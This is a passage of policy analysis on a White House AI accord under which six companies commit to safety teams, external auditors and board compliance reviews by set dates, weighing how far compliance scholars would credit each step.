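The White House accord will produce evidence sooner. On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and aims to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Many developers already had safety teams, so Downs and his colleagues would give little credit for forming one. Hiring an auditor is a larger commitment, but they would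 want to know whether the auditor can read the logs and whether a company has ever delayed a model because of what the auditor found. Chayes and Chayes would ask whether there are enough qualified auditors for six companies to hire in four weeks.
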